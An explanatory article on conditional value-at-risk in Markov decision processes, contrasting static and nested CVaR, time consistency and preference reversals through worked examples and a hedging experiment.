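# Time consistency of dynamic CVaR: why a policy's computed value can differ from the CVaR of its return

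## What is the CVaR of a policy's return?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures risk by averaging the worst part of a range of possible outcomes. At level 0.05, for example, it is the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes. It comes from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall or average value-at-risk (*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, 2025), and banking regulators have adopted it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, use it for problems where rare disasters can occur despite a good average outcome, such as autonomous driving and choosing a treatment for HIV.

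The CVaR of a single uncertain payment takes a few lines of arithmetic, but sequences of decisions are harder. The usual algorithms work backwards, one decision at a time. This works for averages because the average of a total is the sum of the averages at each step, but CVaR does not break up so simply. One popular remedy attaches a risk level to each state. The value it computes for a policy can be higher than the CVaR of the rewards the policy actually collects, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

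### Decision processes, policies and returns

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. At each step, an agent picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. Here the process runs for a fixed number of steps.

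Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, built a very small process of this kind. From the start, the agent lands in state s1 or state s2 with equal probability. State s2 offers no choice and pays 200. State s1 offers three actions:

- a1 pays −600 with probability 1/4 and 600 with probability 3/4;
- a2 pays 0 for certain;
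- a3 pays −100 or 400 with equal chance.

A policy is a rule for picking actions. In general it can use the whole history of states and actions so far, but a Markov policy uses only the current state. The return is the total reward over one run, a random quantity whose distribution depends on the policy. Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but the example has none. Only s1 offers a choice, so the process has three deterministic policies, one for each action, and all three are Markov. The table gives their returns as seen from the start, before the agent knows which state it will reach.

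| Action in s1 | Possible returns (probability) | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | −600 (1/8), 200 (1/2), 600 (3/8) | 250 |
| a2 | 0 (1/2), 200 (1/2) | 100 |
| a3 | −100 (1/4), 200 (1/2), 400 (1/4) | 175 |

An agent that maximizes the mean return takes a1 and accepts a one-in-eight chance of losing 600. For that objective, a Markov policy is good enough in any process. But when the objective is CVaR, the best policy may have to depend on the history, as Godbout and Durand (2025) explain in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*.

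### Value-at-risk, and why it is not enough

CVaR builds on an older measure, value-at-risk (VaR), which marks the edge of the bad tail. For rewards, the VaR at level α is the smallest number z such that the return is at most z with probability at least α. For action a1, the return is −600 with probability 1/8 and at most 200 with probability 5/8. Only the second probability reaches α = 0.5, so the VaR is 200. The VaR for a3 is also 200.

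Action a2 returns 0 half the time and 200 half the time, so any value from 0 to 200 could mark the edge of the worst half. The definition above picks 0, and Hau and colleagues use a definition that picks 200. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, distinguish the two as the lower and upper quantiles. They point out that an estimate of the quantile from repeated samples does not converge in such a case. If someone ran a2 repeatedly and tracked the median return, it would keep jumping between 0 and 200, however many runs they made.

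A bigger defect is that VaR does not depend on how large the losses in the tail are. It is 200 for both a1 and a3, although one of them can lose 600 and the other at most 100. VaR can also penalise diversification. Acerbi and Tasche give the case of two risky bonds that never default together. Suppose each loses 100 with probability 4%, and take the worst 5% of cases. Each bond alone has a VaR of zero, since default is rarer than 5%. The pair loses 100 with probability 8%, so its VaR is 100. CVaR, the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, is 80 for each bond and 100 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

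This is one of four properties that make a risk measure "coherent", and CVaR has all four. The other three, stated in terms of rewards, are that improving the return in every outcome never lowers the value, adding a fixed amount to every return raises the value by that amount, and doubling every return doubles the value.

### The tail average, and the outcome on its edge

The CVaR at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 the CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it falls towards the worst possible outcome, so a smaller α means more caution.

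The definition needs some care when a single outcome straddles the edge of the tail, and in a process with finitely many states and rewards this happens all the time. Consider a3 at α = 0.5. The worst outcome, −100, has probability 1/4 and fills half of the tail. The next one, 200, has probability 1/2, but the tail has room for only another 1/4. The rule is to split it: 1/4 goes into the tail and the rest stays out. The average is then (1/4 × −100 + 1/4 × 200) divided by 1/2, which is 50. In general, with v for the value-at-risk and Z for the return:

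CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) × ( the sum of probability × outcome over outcomes below v, plus v × (α − P(Z < v)) )

The last term covers the part of the edge outcome that fits in the tail. An abstract on *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes how CVaR "splits the atom" of probability at the VaR.

For continuous distributions, CVaR is the mean of the return given that it is at or below the VaR. That formula is wrong here because it includes all of the probability at 200, giving 100 for a3 and 40 for a1 instead of the correct 50 and 0. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) avoids the issue by assuming that the distribution has no jumps. Their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers the general case, including discrete outcomes.

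Acerbi and Tasche also proved that CVaR can be estimated by running a policy n times and averaging the worst αn returns, with αn rounded down. As n grows, this average converges to the CVaR with probability 1, even where the quantile estimate keeps jumping. For a2, the average of the worst half converges to 0.

### The threshold form and the reweighting form

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way to compute CVaR without first finding the VaR. Translated to rewards, it reads:

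CVaR_α(Z) = the maximum over z of { z − (1/α) × E[(z − Z)⁺] }

Here (z − Z)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of the threshold z, or zero if it doesn't, and E is the average over outcomes. Raising z by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and increases the penalty by P(Z < z)/α times that amount. So raising z increases the expression as long as less than α of the probability lies below z, and the maximum is at the value-at-risk. Substituting v for z and collecting terms gives the tail average, with the edge outcome split correctly. For a3 the expression is −100 at z = −100, rises to 50 at z = 200, and falls to −50 at z = 400.

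For any fixed z, the expression is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, so its maximum over z is a convex function of them. Choosing randomly between two actions therefore cannot give a higher CVaR than the better of the two, so we can ignore randomised policies in the example. Because the shortfall depends on the total return, what the agent has already collected affects how much further risk is worth taking. One family of exact methods keeps a running total for this reason.

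The third form looks at probabilities instead of thresholds. Imagine an adversary who may multiply the probability of each outcome by a factor between 0 and 1/α, provided the new probabilities still add up to 1. CVaR is the lowest mean return that the adversary can bring about:

CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum of E[ξ(Z) × Z], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ(Z)] = 1

The adversary does best by giving the worst outcome the largest factor allowed, then the next worst, until the probabilities sum to 1. At α = 0.5 the largest factor is 2. For a3, the probability of −100 doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, the probability of 200 stays at 1/2 (a factor of 1), and the probability of 400 drops to 0. The mean is again 50. At α = 1 the largest factor is 1, so the adversary can't change anything and CVaR is the plain mean.

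Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, used this form to interpret CVaR as protection against a faulty model. They showed that CVaR equals the worst-case mean when the adversary distorts individual transition probabilities, as long as the factors along any one trajectory multiply to no more than 1/α. Because this limit applies to the whole trajectory, the adversary cannot use all of it at every step. Their step-by-step method, which carries a risk level from state to state, starts from the same idea.

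All three forms agree on all three actions at α = 0.5:

| Action in s1 | Average of the worst half | Best threshold z | Lowest reweighted mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1/8 × −600 + 3/8 × 200) ÷ 1/2 | z = 200: 200 − 2 × (1/8 × 800) | 1/4 × −600 + 3/4 × 200 | 0 |
| a2 | (1/2 × 0) ÷ 1/2 | any z from 0 to 200: z − 2 × (1/2 × z) | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| a3 | (1/4 × −100 + 1/4 × 200) ÷ 1/2 | z = 200: 200 − 2 × (1/4 × 300) | 1/2 × −100 + 1/2 × 200 | 50 |

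So an agent that maximises the CVaR at level 0.5 should choose a3, although a1 has the best average return and a2 has the best worst case. These three CVaRs are static, meaning that each is computed once, on the whole return, as seen from the start.

### Costs, losses and the meaning of the level

CVaR formulas can't always be copied from one paper to another, because papers use different conventions for the sign and the level. Chow and colleagues work with costs, so their CVaR is the average of the highest outcomes and they minimise it. Acerbi and Tasche treat low values as bad, as here, but flip the sign of the tail average so that a typical risk is a positive number. Rockafellar and Uryasev use a confidence level of 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99 and average the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of losses, so their 0.95 is α = 0.05 in the notation used here. A paper's level is the size of the tail if CVaR equals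 the plain mean at level 1, and the confidence if it equals the plain mean at level 0.

The CVaR of a return is minus the CVaR of the corresponding cost, where cost is minus reward. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) has to make this conversion for a well-known method by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott, who minimised the CVaR of a cost.

Applying the loss formula to rewards without converting it can make an agent seek risk instead of avoiding it. Hau and colleagues found a published decomposition, by Xiaocheng Li and co-authors, whose measure has the form of the loss formula but takes rewards as input. The measure averages the best outcomes instead of the worst, and it is not coherent. In the example at level 0.5, it would give 500 for a1, 300 for a3 and 200 for a2, so an agent that maximised it would pick a1, the gamble with the 600 loss.

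### Two things with the name "dynamic CVaR"

The word "dynamic" causes a different confusion, because it can refer to two computations that give different numbers.

In the first sense, the measure itself changes. Coache and Jaimungal (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, build a dynamic risk measure out of one-step measures. They compute the risk at the last step, treat the result as the outcome of the step before, apply the measure again, and repeat back to the start. When the measure at every step is CVaR, *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) calls the result nested CVaR, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) calls it iterated CVaR. For a3 at α = 0.5, the worst half of the outcomes in s1 is −100. From the start, the agent then faces −100 or 200 with equal chance, so the nested CVaR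 is −100, while the static CVaR is 50. A 2023 thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, lists as a drawback that such recursive evaluation compounds the risk of poor outcomes at every step. The advantage of nested CVaR is time consistency, which static CVaR lacks. Time consistency roughly guarantees that a plan that looks best today will not look worse than an alternative tomorrow.

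The second sense keeps static CVaR as the target and changes only how it is computed. Godbout and Durand use "dynamic decomposition" for the risk-level recursion of Chow and colleagues. This recursion also works one transition at a time, but it updates the risk level at each transition instead of applying the same α everywhere. The updates are meant to make the result equal the CVaR of the whole return. For a Markov policy such as "always take a3", they do, and the recursion gives 50, the static value. For policies that choose actions based on the risk level, the recursion can give a number above the static CVaR. Godbout and Durand call the difference the CVaR evaluation gap.

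## Why can a CVaR preference reverse partway through?

At the start of the example, with α = 0.5, a3 is the best plan, with a CVaR of 50 against 0 for a1 and a2. Suppose the agent follows this plan, reaches s1, and recomputes the CVaR at the same level for only the remaining rewards. The worst half of a3's outcomes in s1 is a reward of −100, so its CVaR is now −100. Action a2 still gives 0 for certain. For a1, the worst half is −600 with probability 1/4 and 600 with probability 1/4, which averages to 0. So a3 is now the worst of the three actions, although the agent has learned nothing new about any of them.

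| Plan for s1 | CVaR at the start | CVaR in s1 | CVaR in s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| a2 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| a3 | 50 | −100 | 200 |

State s2 gives 200 under every plan. So a2 is better than a3 in one of the two states and equal in the other, but it is still worse when evaluated from the start.

### How s2 affects the choice in s1

At the start, the agent averages the worst half of all outcomes (the tail), which can come from either state. Under a2, the whole tail comes from s1, because the 0 has probability 1/2. Under a3, only half of the tail comes from s1 (the −100), and the rest is the 200 from s2. Switching from a2 to a3 therefore lowers half of the tail by 100 and raises the other half by 200, for an average gain of 50.

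Once the agent is in s1, the 200 can no longer happen. The worst half of the outcomes from s1 is just the −100, with nothing from s2 to offset it.

The reward in s2 therefore determines which action in s1 looks best from the start. If that reward were x, with x between 0 and 400, the CVaR of a3 would be x/2 − 50, while that of a2 would stay at 0. So a3 is better if x is more than 100, and a2 is better if x is less. If the reward were −1,000, s2 would fill the tail by itself, and the choice in s1 wouldn't affect the CVaR. The reward in s2 can't change how the plans rank by mean, because it adds 100 to the mean of every plan.

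The reversal also occurs at levels other than 0.5. Hau and colleagues found that a3 is the only optimal plan for starting levels between 0.375 and 0.6875. In s1, however, a3 is not the best action at any level, because a2 is best below 0.5 and a1 is best above it. An agent that starts at a level in that range and re-evaluates at the same level in s1 will therefore abandon a3. The new choice is not always more cautious. At α = 0.6, the agent switches to a1, the gamble that can lose 600.

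### Consistent evaluations and consistent policies

"Time consistency" has two meanings, and the example violates both. The first applies to evaluations, the numbers an agent assigns to plans at each point in time. Evaluations are time consistent if a plan that pays the same today as another and is at least as good in every state tomorrow is also at least as good today. CVaR at 0.5 violates this condition for a2 and a3.

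Gérard, De Lara and Chancelier (2019), in *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula*, call this the "usual" version and also define a weaker one, in which two plans that give the same reward today and are equally good in every state tomorrow must be equally good today. CVaR does not satisfy even the weaker version. Their counterexample, restated here in rewards instead of costs, has four equally likely scenarios, and tomorrow the agent learns whether it is in the first pair or the second. Plan A gives −3 in both scenarios of the first pair, and −2 or −1 in the second. Plan B gives −1 or −3 in the first pair, and −2 in both scenarios of the second. Tomorrow, the CVaR at 0.5 is the worse outcome of the pair, so for both plans it is −3 in the first pair and −2 in the second. Today, it is the average of the worst two of the four outcomes, which is −3 for plan A and −2.5 for plan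 B.

Gérard and colleagues proved that the weaker property holds exactly when there is a formula for computing today's value from today's reward and tomorrow's values. In the counterexample, the two plans have the same values tomorrow but different values today, so no such formula exists for CVaR at a single fixed level. The usual backward algorithms, which keep one value per state, therefore don't work.

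In the second meaning, a policy is time consistent if it is optimal at the start and the rest of it is still optimal at every later point. "Always take a3" is optimal at the start for α = 0.5 but not in s1, so it is inconsistent. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, use "time consistency" only for policies and call the property of evaluations "dynamic consistency". Other papers use "time consistency" for evaluations too, so it is worth checking which meaning a paper uses.

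A consistent optimal policy does not guarantee a consistent evaluation, or vice versa. At α = 0.25, a2 is the best plan at the start and also the best action in s1, so the optimal policy is consistent. But CVaR at 0.25 is not a consistent evaluation, and it can produce reversals in other processes. Moghimi and Ku cite a theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer about convex risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes. Under this theorem, applying such a measure step by step gives the same answer as applying it once only if the measure belongs to the entropic family, which is based on the average of an exponential of the outcome. The two extremes of that family are the mean and the worst case, which are CVaR at α = 1 and α = 0. CVaR at any level in between is outside the family.

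A plan that is optimal today can also stop being optimal later when the risk measure is time consistent. Shapiro and Ugurlu (2016) showed this in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs*, using the worst case as the measure. In their example, chance picks one of two branches. The agent can choose any loss between 1 and 2 in the first branch, and any loss between 4 and 8 in the second. The best achievable worst case is a loss of 4. A plan that accepts a loss of 2 in the first branch and 4 in the second has that worst case, so it is optimal today. If the agent reaches the first branch, the plan is no longer optimal, because the agent could lose 1 instead of 2.

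A consistent evaluation does guarantee a consistent policy if there is only one optimal policy, or if the evaluation is strictly monotone, meaning that improving any possible outcome raises the value. CVaR with α < 1 is not strictly monotone, because outcomes outside the tail don't affect it. For example, if a3 paid 1,000 instead of 400, its CVaR at the start would still be 50. So even nested CVaR, which is a consistent evaluation, can have optimal plans that don't stay optimal. Moghimi and Ku note that mixing in any positive weight on the plain mean restores strict monotonicity.

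### Re-evaluate, commit or plan ahead

An agent whose preferences reverse can respond in three ways. It can re-evaluate at every step with the same α and follow whatever looks best at the time. It can commit to the plan it made at the start. Or it can predict its own later choices and plan around them.

Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, describe re-evaluation as the prevalent approach among practitioners, since a single risk measure is easy to specify and calibrate. It is also used in distributional reinforcement learning, where agents learn the whole distribution of the return and then pick actions with a fixed risk measure at every step. Moghimi and Ku warn that the resulting policies optimise neither a static nor a dynamic risk measure.

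In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Chris Gagne and Peter Dayan built a small problem that distinguishes re-evaluation from commitment, which they call fixed CVaR (fCVaR) and precommitted CVaR (pCVaR). The agent starts in state A with α = 0.1. Going left always gives a reward of −4. Going right gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and leads to state B with probability 0.1. In B, going right gives a reward of 0, and going left gives −2 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9.

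| Plan | CVaR at 0.1, from A | CVaR at 0.1, in B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in A, then left in B | 0.7 | −2 |
| Right in A, then right in B | 0 | 0 |

A fixed-CVaR agent plans to go left in B because that plan has a CVaR of 0.7. Once it reaches B, going left has a CVaR of −2 and going right has a CVaR of 0, so it goes right. The resulting return has a CVaR of 0.

The committed agent goes left in B, which Gagne and Dayan describe as a change of α from 0.1 in A to 1.0 in B. State B has probability 0.1, the same as the tail, and all its outcomes are worse than the 2 available elsewhere. From A, the tail is therefore the whole of B, and its average is the mean of B, which is 0.7 for left and 0 for right.

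Adjusting the level in this way does not always keep an agent to its plan. In the running example, no level in s1 makes a3 the best action, so an agent committed to a3 has to remember the action itself or something else that identifies the plan, such as the fixed target that running-total methods use.

Gagne and Dayan also compared the two approaches in a small gridworld above a lava pit. Leaving the grid on the right gives a reward of 3, leaving on the left gives −2, and falling into the lava gives −15. Any move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often as moves to the left. At α = 0.18, the committed agent heads right from every cell, even in the bottom row. The fixed-CVaR agent also sets off to the right, but it turns back if it slips to the second or third row. An agent that *started* in the bottom row at the same α would go left. The committed agent doesn't, because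 it already counts the bottom row as part of the bad tail, and going left there would make the tail worse. Gagne and Dayan computed the committed policy with a method based on the risk-level recursion, the main target of Hau and colleagues' critique. That recursion can miss the best policy, so the policy they show may not be exactly optimal.

It isn't clear which of these approaches people use. Gagne and Dayan fitted a CVaR model to the choices of 792 people in a two-step decision task, but the task was so simple that the different versions of CVaR gave equivalent results. They suspect that people drop their commitments when earlier outcomes seem irreversible.

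The third response, planning ahead, avoids the disappointment of re-evaluation but can't reach the value of commitment. To see the difference, change the problem so that going left in A pays a sure 0.3 instead of costing 4:

| Agent | Value it expects in A | What it does | CVaR of its return, from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-evaluates | 0.7 | Right, then right in B | 0 |
| Plans ahead | 0.3 | Left | 0.3 |
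| Commits | 0.7 | Right, then left in B | 0.7 |

The agent that plans ahead knows it would go right in B, so going right in A is worth only 0 to it. It takes the 0.3 instead. A binding commitment to going left in B would be worth up to 0.4 to it. Planning ahead doesn't help in the running example because the agent has no decision to make before it reaches s1, but a binding commitment to a3 is worth up to 50.

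The idea of time consistency is much older than CVaR. Gérard and colleagues trace it to the economist Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s on people who plan their consumption and later deviate from the plan. They describe consistency as a deal a person makes with their later selves. A computer program can sometimes keep such a deal just by storing the plan, but people may need burdensome arrangements to hold themselves to it.

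### Is the reversal irrational?

Iancu and colleagues report that theorists have criticised time inconsistency as "a staple of irrational behavior". It seems odd for someone to prefer a3 to a2 now if, whatever happens, they will later prefer a2 or be indifferent between them.

The reversal can also cost the agent money. An agent that holds a2 and re-evaluates at α = 0.5 will pay 40 at the start to swap a2 for a3, since 50 − 40 is more than 0. If it lands in s1, it will pay another 90 to swap back, since −90 is better than −100, and it ends up with a2 after paying 130. If it lands in s2, it has paid 40 for nothing. In either state, it would have been better off refusing both trades.

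This is a good argument against re-evaluation, but not against commitment. A committed agent makes the first trade and refuses the second, which gives its return a CVaR of 10 after costs instead of 0. Its goal, the average of the worst half of all runs, is clear and doesn't change. Moghimi and Ku defend static risk measures partly because they consider them easier to interpret. In their account, a decision maker chooses a risk preference at the start, and the preference that applies later may change as new information comes in. In one simulated trading run, their agent optimised CVaR at level 0.5 from the start, and the equivalent level at later steps ranged from 0 to 0.819.

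People still disagree about whether outcomes that can no longer happen should influence a choice. In s1, the committed agent accepts an even chance of losing 100 because it would have received 200 in s2, which it can no longer reach. This makes sense for a hospital that sets a treatment policy for thousands of patients and wants the worst-off half to do as well as possible. It makes less sense to a patient already in s1, who doesn't benefit when patients in s2 do well. The right answer seems to depend on whether the person who bears the risk also set the goal, and on whether they face the process many times or once.

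Inconsistency also rules out the usual backward algorithms. Iancu and colleagues point out that replacing the measure with a consistent one solves this, but the new measure is harder to interpret and isn't directly related to the original. Managers they spoke to also worried that it would be "overly conservative".

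## Does applying CVaR at every step remove the inconsistency?

Nested CVaR does make evaluations consistent, but it does so by changing the objective. Working backwards from the last step, the value of a state is the CVaR of the next reward plus the value of the next state:

V_t(s) = CVaR_α( R + V_{t+1}(S′) )

Here R is the next reward, S′ is the next state, and the value after the last step is 0. The level α is the same at every step.

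In the running example at α = 0.5, the value at the start is simply the lower of the values of s1 and s2.

| Action in s1 | Value of s1 | Value of s2 | Nested CVaR at the start | Static CVaR at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| a3 | −100 | 200 | −100 | 50 |

So a3, which has the best static CVaR, now comes last. Its nested value is the return when the agent lands in s1 and then loses 100, which happens in only a quarter of runs.

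### Why the evaluations are consistent

Suppose plans A and B give the same reward now, and A's nested value is at least as high as B's in every possible next state. Then the reward plus the next value is at least as high under A in every outcome. CVaR never falls when every outcome stays the same or improves, so A's nested value is also at least as high now. The same argument applies at every step back to the start.

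Nested CVaR is easy to optimise for the same reason. Raising the value of a later state never lowers the value of an earlier one, so an algorithm can pick the best action in each state, store its value and move back a step. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025) write out this recursion for costs in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*. The resulting policy needs only the current state and the step number, not past rewards.

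A converse also holds under three conditions: a stream of zero costs has zero risk, higher costs never reduce the risk, and a cost already known today adds its full amount to the risk. Any time-consistent measure that meets these conditions must be a chain of one-step measures. The one-step measures don't have to be CVaR, and if they are, the level can differ from step to step.

### The value depends on when the uncertainty resolves

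Two plans with the same distribution of returns can have different nested values. If a single draw decided the return of a3, there would be only one step, and the nested CVaR would equal the static CVaR of 50. The nested CVaR is instead −100 because the agent learns its state before its reward.

The difference can grow with the number of steps. Suppose an agent wins or loses 1 on each of ten fair coin flips. At α = 0.5, the static CVaR of the total is about −2.5. The nested CVaR is −10, because the worse half of every flip is a loss. The total is −10 only if the agent loses all ten flips, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

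Dividing the same risk into more steps therefore changes the value, even if the agent has no decisions to make. A trader who evaluates a fixed portfolio every day can get a much worse value than one who evaluates it every month. The meaning of α in a nested CVaR is therefore hard to pin down, since α = 0.05 implies very different degrees of risk aversion to the same total risk over two steps and over 250.

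### Is nested CVaR always more cautious?

Iancu and colleagues show that nested CVaR is not always more cautious than the CVaR of the return, although these examples seem to support the managers' worry that consistent measures are too conservative.

For example, suppose an agent lands in one of two equally likely states. The first gives a reward of 0, and the second gives −1,000 with probability 0.1 and 1,000 with probability 0.9. Over the whole process, the return is −1,000 with probability 0.05, 0 with probability 0.5 and 1,000 with probability 0.45. At α = 0.5, the static CVaR is the mean of the worst half of this distribution. That half consists of the 0.05 probability of −1,000 and 0.45 of the probability of 0, so the static CVaR is (0.05 × −1,000 + 0.45 × 0) / 0.5 = −100.

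For the nested CVaR, the worst half of the risky state consists of −1,000 with probability 0.1 and 1,000 with probability 0.4, which averages to 600. The agent then faces 0 or 600 at the start, and the worst half is 0. The possible loss of 1,000 has no effect on the final value because gains in the same state offset it at the first stage, and the whole state then falls outside the tail at the second.

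The reweighting form shows how the difference can go either way. At α = 0.5, the static adversary can multiply the probability of any complete outcome by up to 2. It doubles the probability of −1,000 from 0.05 to 0.1 and puts the remaining 0.9 on the state that pays 0. This raises the probability of the loss within the risky state from 0.1 to 1. The nested adversary can multiply probabilities by at most 2 at each step, so it can raise that probability only to 0.2. The risky state is then worth 600, so the nested adversary puts all the probability on the other state.

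However, the nested adversary can apply its factor of 2 twice along the same path. Under a3 in the running example, it raises the probability of −100 from 1/4 to 1, which the static adversary can't do. Nested CVaR therefore penalizes several steps of moderately bad luck more than static CVaR does, but it can penalize a rare disaster less when the disaster is inside a state that is good on average.

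This also happens in the running example at other levels. At α = 0.6, the static CVaR of a1, the gamble that can lose 600, is about 33, while its nested CVaR is about 117. Nested CVaR ranks a1 first, ahead of a2 at 33 and a3 at 19, whereas static CVaR ranks a3 first, at 75.

### How closely can a consistent measure match static CVaR?

Iancu and colleagues worked out how far, as a ratio, a consistent measure can be from an inconsistent one. They compare non-negative losses, because the ratio is meaningless if either measure can be negative. Rewards can be converted to such losses by subtracting each return from the best possible return.

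If the levels at the T steps are α₁ to α_T, the nested CVaR of a loss is never more than

α / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

times the static CVaR at level α, or never more than the static CVaR itself if this number is below 1. With the same α at every step, the limit is (1/α) to the power T − 1. For α = 0.05, that is 20 for two steps and 400 for three. The formula follows from the adversary's limits: the nested adversary can multiply the probability of a path by 1/α at each step, while the static adversary can do so only once. For a3 at α = 0.5, the shortfall from 400 is 350 under static CVaR and 500 under nested CVaR, a ratio of 1.4 against a limit of 2.

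The formula also shows that nested CVaR is never more cautious than the CVaR of the return at level α when the levels of the steps multiply to at least α. For example, two steps at level 0.71 are enough when α is 0.5. Using CVaR at level α at one step and the plain mean at the other also guarantees this.

It is harder to guarantee that the nested value is never less cautious than static CVaR. Iancu and colleagues found the measure closest to static CVaR that is coherent, time consistent and always at least as cautious. At the start, it uses CVaR at level α. In a later state reached with probability p, it uses the worst case if p is at most 1 − α, and CVaR at level (p − 1 + α)/p otherwise. At α = 0.05, it uses the worst case in every later state with a probability of 95% or less.

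In the running example at α = 0.5, this rule applies the worst case in both s1 and s2. The values at the start are −600 for a1, 0 for a2 and −100 for a3. In the problem with the rare loss of 1,000, the value is −1,000, although the static CVaR is −100. Reversing the order, with the worst case at the start and CVaR in the later states, still gives 0 in that problem, which misses the loss.

With two steps, each with ten equally likely outcomes, and α = 0.05, the closest time-consistent measure that never understates the risk can give a loss up to 5 times as high as static CVaR. The closest nested CVaR that never overstates the risk uses a level of about 0.22 at both steps, and static CVaR is at most about 2.2 times as high as this measure. Iancu and colleagues found that measures that never overstate risk are always the tighter approximation in two-step problems of this kind, but they become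 much harder to compute as the number of steps grows.

### Why no measure has every desirable property

No cleverer choice of one-step measure can remove the conflict. Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem, described earlier, leaves only the entropic family if the measure must be convex and depend only on the distribution of the return. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines the entropic risk measure for rewards as

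ERM_λ(Z) = −(1/λ) × log E[exp(−λZ)]

where λ > 0 sets the degree of caution. The exponential gives low returns a large weight, and the logarithm converts the average back into units of reward.

The entropic measure is consistent because the average inside its logarithm can be taken in stages, like an ordinary mean. In the running example with λ = 0.01, a3 has a value of about −31 in s1. Combining that with the 200 in s2 gives about 29 at the start, and applying the formula directly to the whole return gives the same number. Action a2 is better than a3 both in s1 (0 versus about −31) and at the start (about 57 versus about 29), so the preference doesn't reverse.

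However, the entropic measure isn't coherent, since doubling every reward doesn't double the value. Doubling the rewards in the example would lower the entropic value of a3 from 29 to about −62. An agent using this measure would treat a bet differently when the stakes change, and someone who switched from dollars to cents would have to adjust λ.

The two extremes of the family, the mean (λ near 0) and the worst case (very large λ), do scale with the stakes. *Controlled Markov Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (Uğurlu, 2018) notes that the mean and the worst case are the only coherent measures that depend only on the distribution and give the same value whether applied in one step or many. This result assumes an "atomless" probability space, meaning one rich enough to support continuous distributions.

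The theorem does not rule out static CVaR, because static CVaR is not time consistent. Nested CVaR is both consistent and coherent, but its value depends on when information arrives as well as on the distribution of the return. Being judged on the total at the end favours static CVaR, because the distribution of that total is what matters. Nested CVaR makes more sense for someone who may have to stop, report or raise money partway through.

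### An optimal plan can still go wrong later

Shapiro and Ugurlu use the worst-case measure in their example to show that an optimal plan can accept a needless loss in the better of two branches. They point out that the example also works for nested CVaR at any level below 1/2. Each step has two equally likely outcomes, so a tail with probability below 1/2 contains only the worse one.

The same thing happens in the running example if s2 also offers an action with a reward of 50. At α = 0.5, the plan "a2 in s1, and 50 in s2" has a nested value of 0 at the start, as does the plan that takes 200 in s2 instead. Both are optimal at the start, but the first gets 150 less whenever the agent reaches s2.

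The cause is that CVaR is not strictly monotone. Shapiro and Ugurlu proved that a coherent risk measure is strictly monotone exactly when the adversary's best reweighting always gives every outcome a positive probability. CVaR fails this condition because its adversary reduces the probability of the best outcomes to 0.

This weakness affects how plans are selected, but the evaluations remain consistent. Working backwards and picking the best action in every state avoids it, because the resulting plan is optimal everywhere. An algorithm that compares whole plans only by their value at the start can return one that is suboptimal in some later states.

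### Static and nested CVaR in a hedging experiment

The examples so far have two steps and a few outcomes. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (Zhang and Godin, 2026) compares the two objectives over 252 steps. The agent sells a one-year option that gives the buyer the right to purchase a mix of four US bank stocks for 100 dollars. The agent receives about 12 dollars for the option and trades the stocks every day to offset the risk, paying 0.1% in transaction costs. The prices come from a simulator fitted to ten years of market data.

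Zhang and Godin trained neural networks to choose the trades. The static agent minimised the CVaR of the final loss. The six dynamic agents minimised nested CVaR with a one-day step, using different loss functions to estimate the risk. The paper's 95% confidence level corresponds to α = 0.05 here. The table shows the static CVaR of the final loss, in dollars, on 10,000 simulated paths. The last column compares the static agent's CVaR with the nested CVaR that the dynamic agents' networks estimated, both excluding the initial payment.

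| α | Static agent | Six dynamic agents | Estimated nested CVaR ÷ static CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 3.76 | 4.31 to 4.58 | 4.8 to 7.2 |
| 0.05 | 4.16 | 4.84 to 5.37 | 6.6 to 8.4 |
| 0.025 | 4.81 | 6.30 to 6.90 | 10.1 to 11.9 |
| 0.01 | 9.42 | 8.77 to 11.05 | 10.1 to 18.6 |

The static agent did best at the three larger levels, as expected, because the table reports the quantity it was trained to minimise. At α = 0.01, four of the six dynamic agents beat it. This points to a training problem, which Zhang and Godin suggest may come from the small number of extreme losses in the samples.

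At α = 0.05, the networks' nested values for the loss were 108 to 138 dollars, on an option that sells for 12. Zhang and Godin checked two of the six agents with a second method and got about 150 dollars for both. But the agents' behaviour was much less extreme, with an actual CVaR only 16% to 29% higher than the static agent's. So the nested value is a poor guide to the losses to expect, even when the policy it produces is reasonable.

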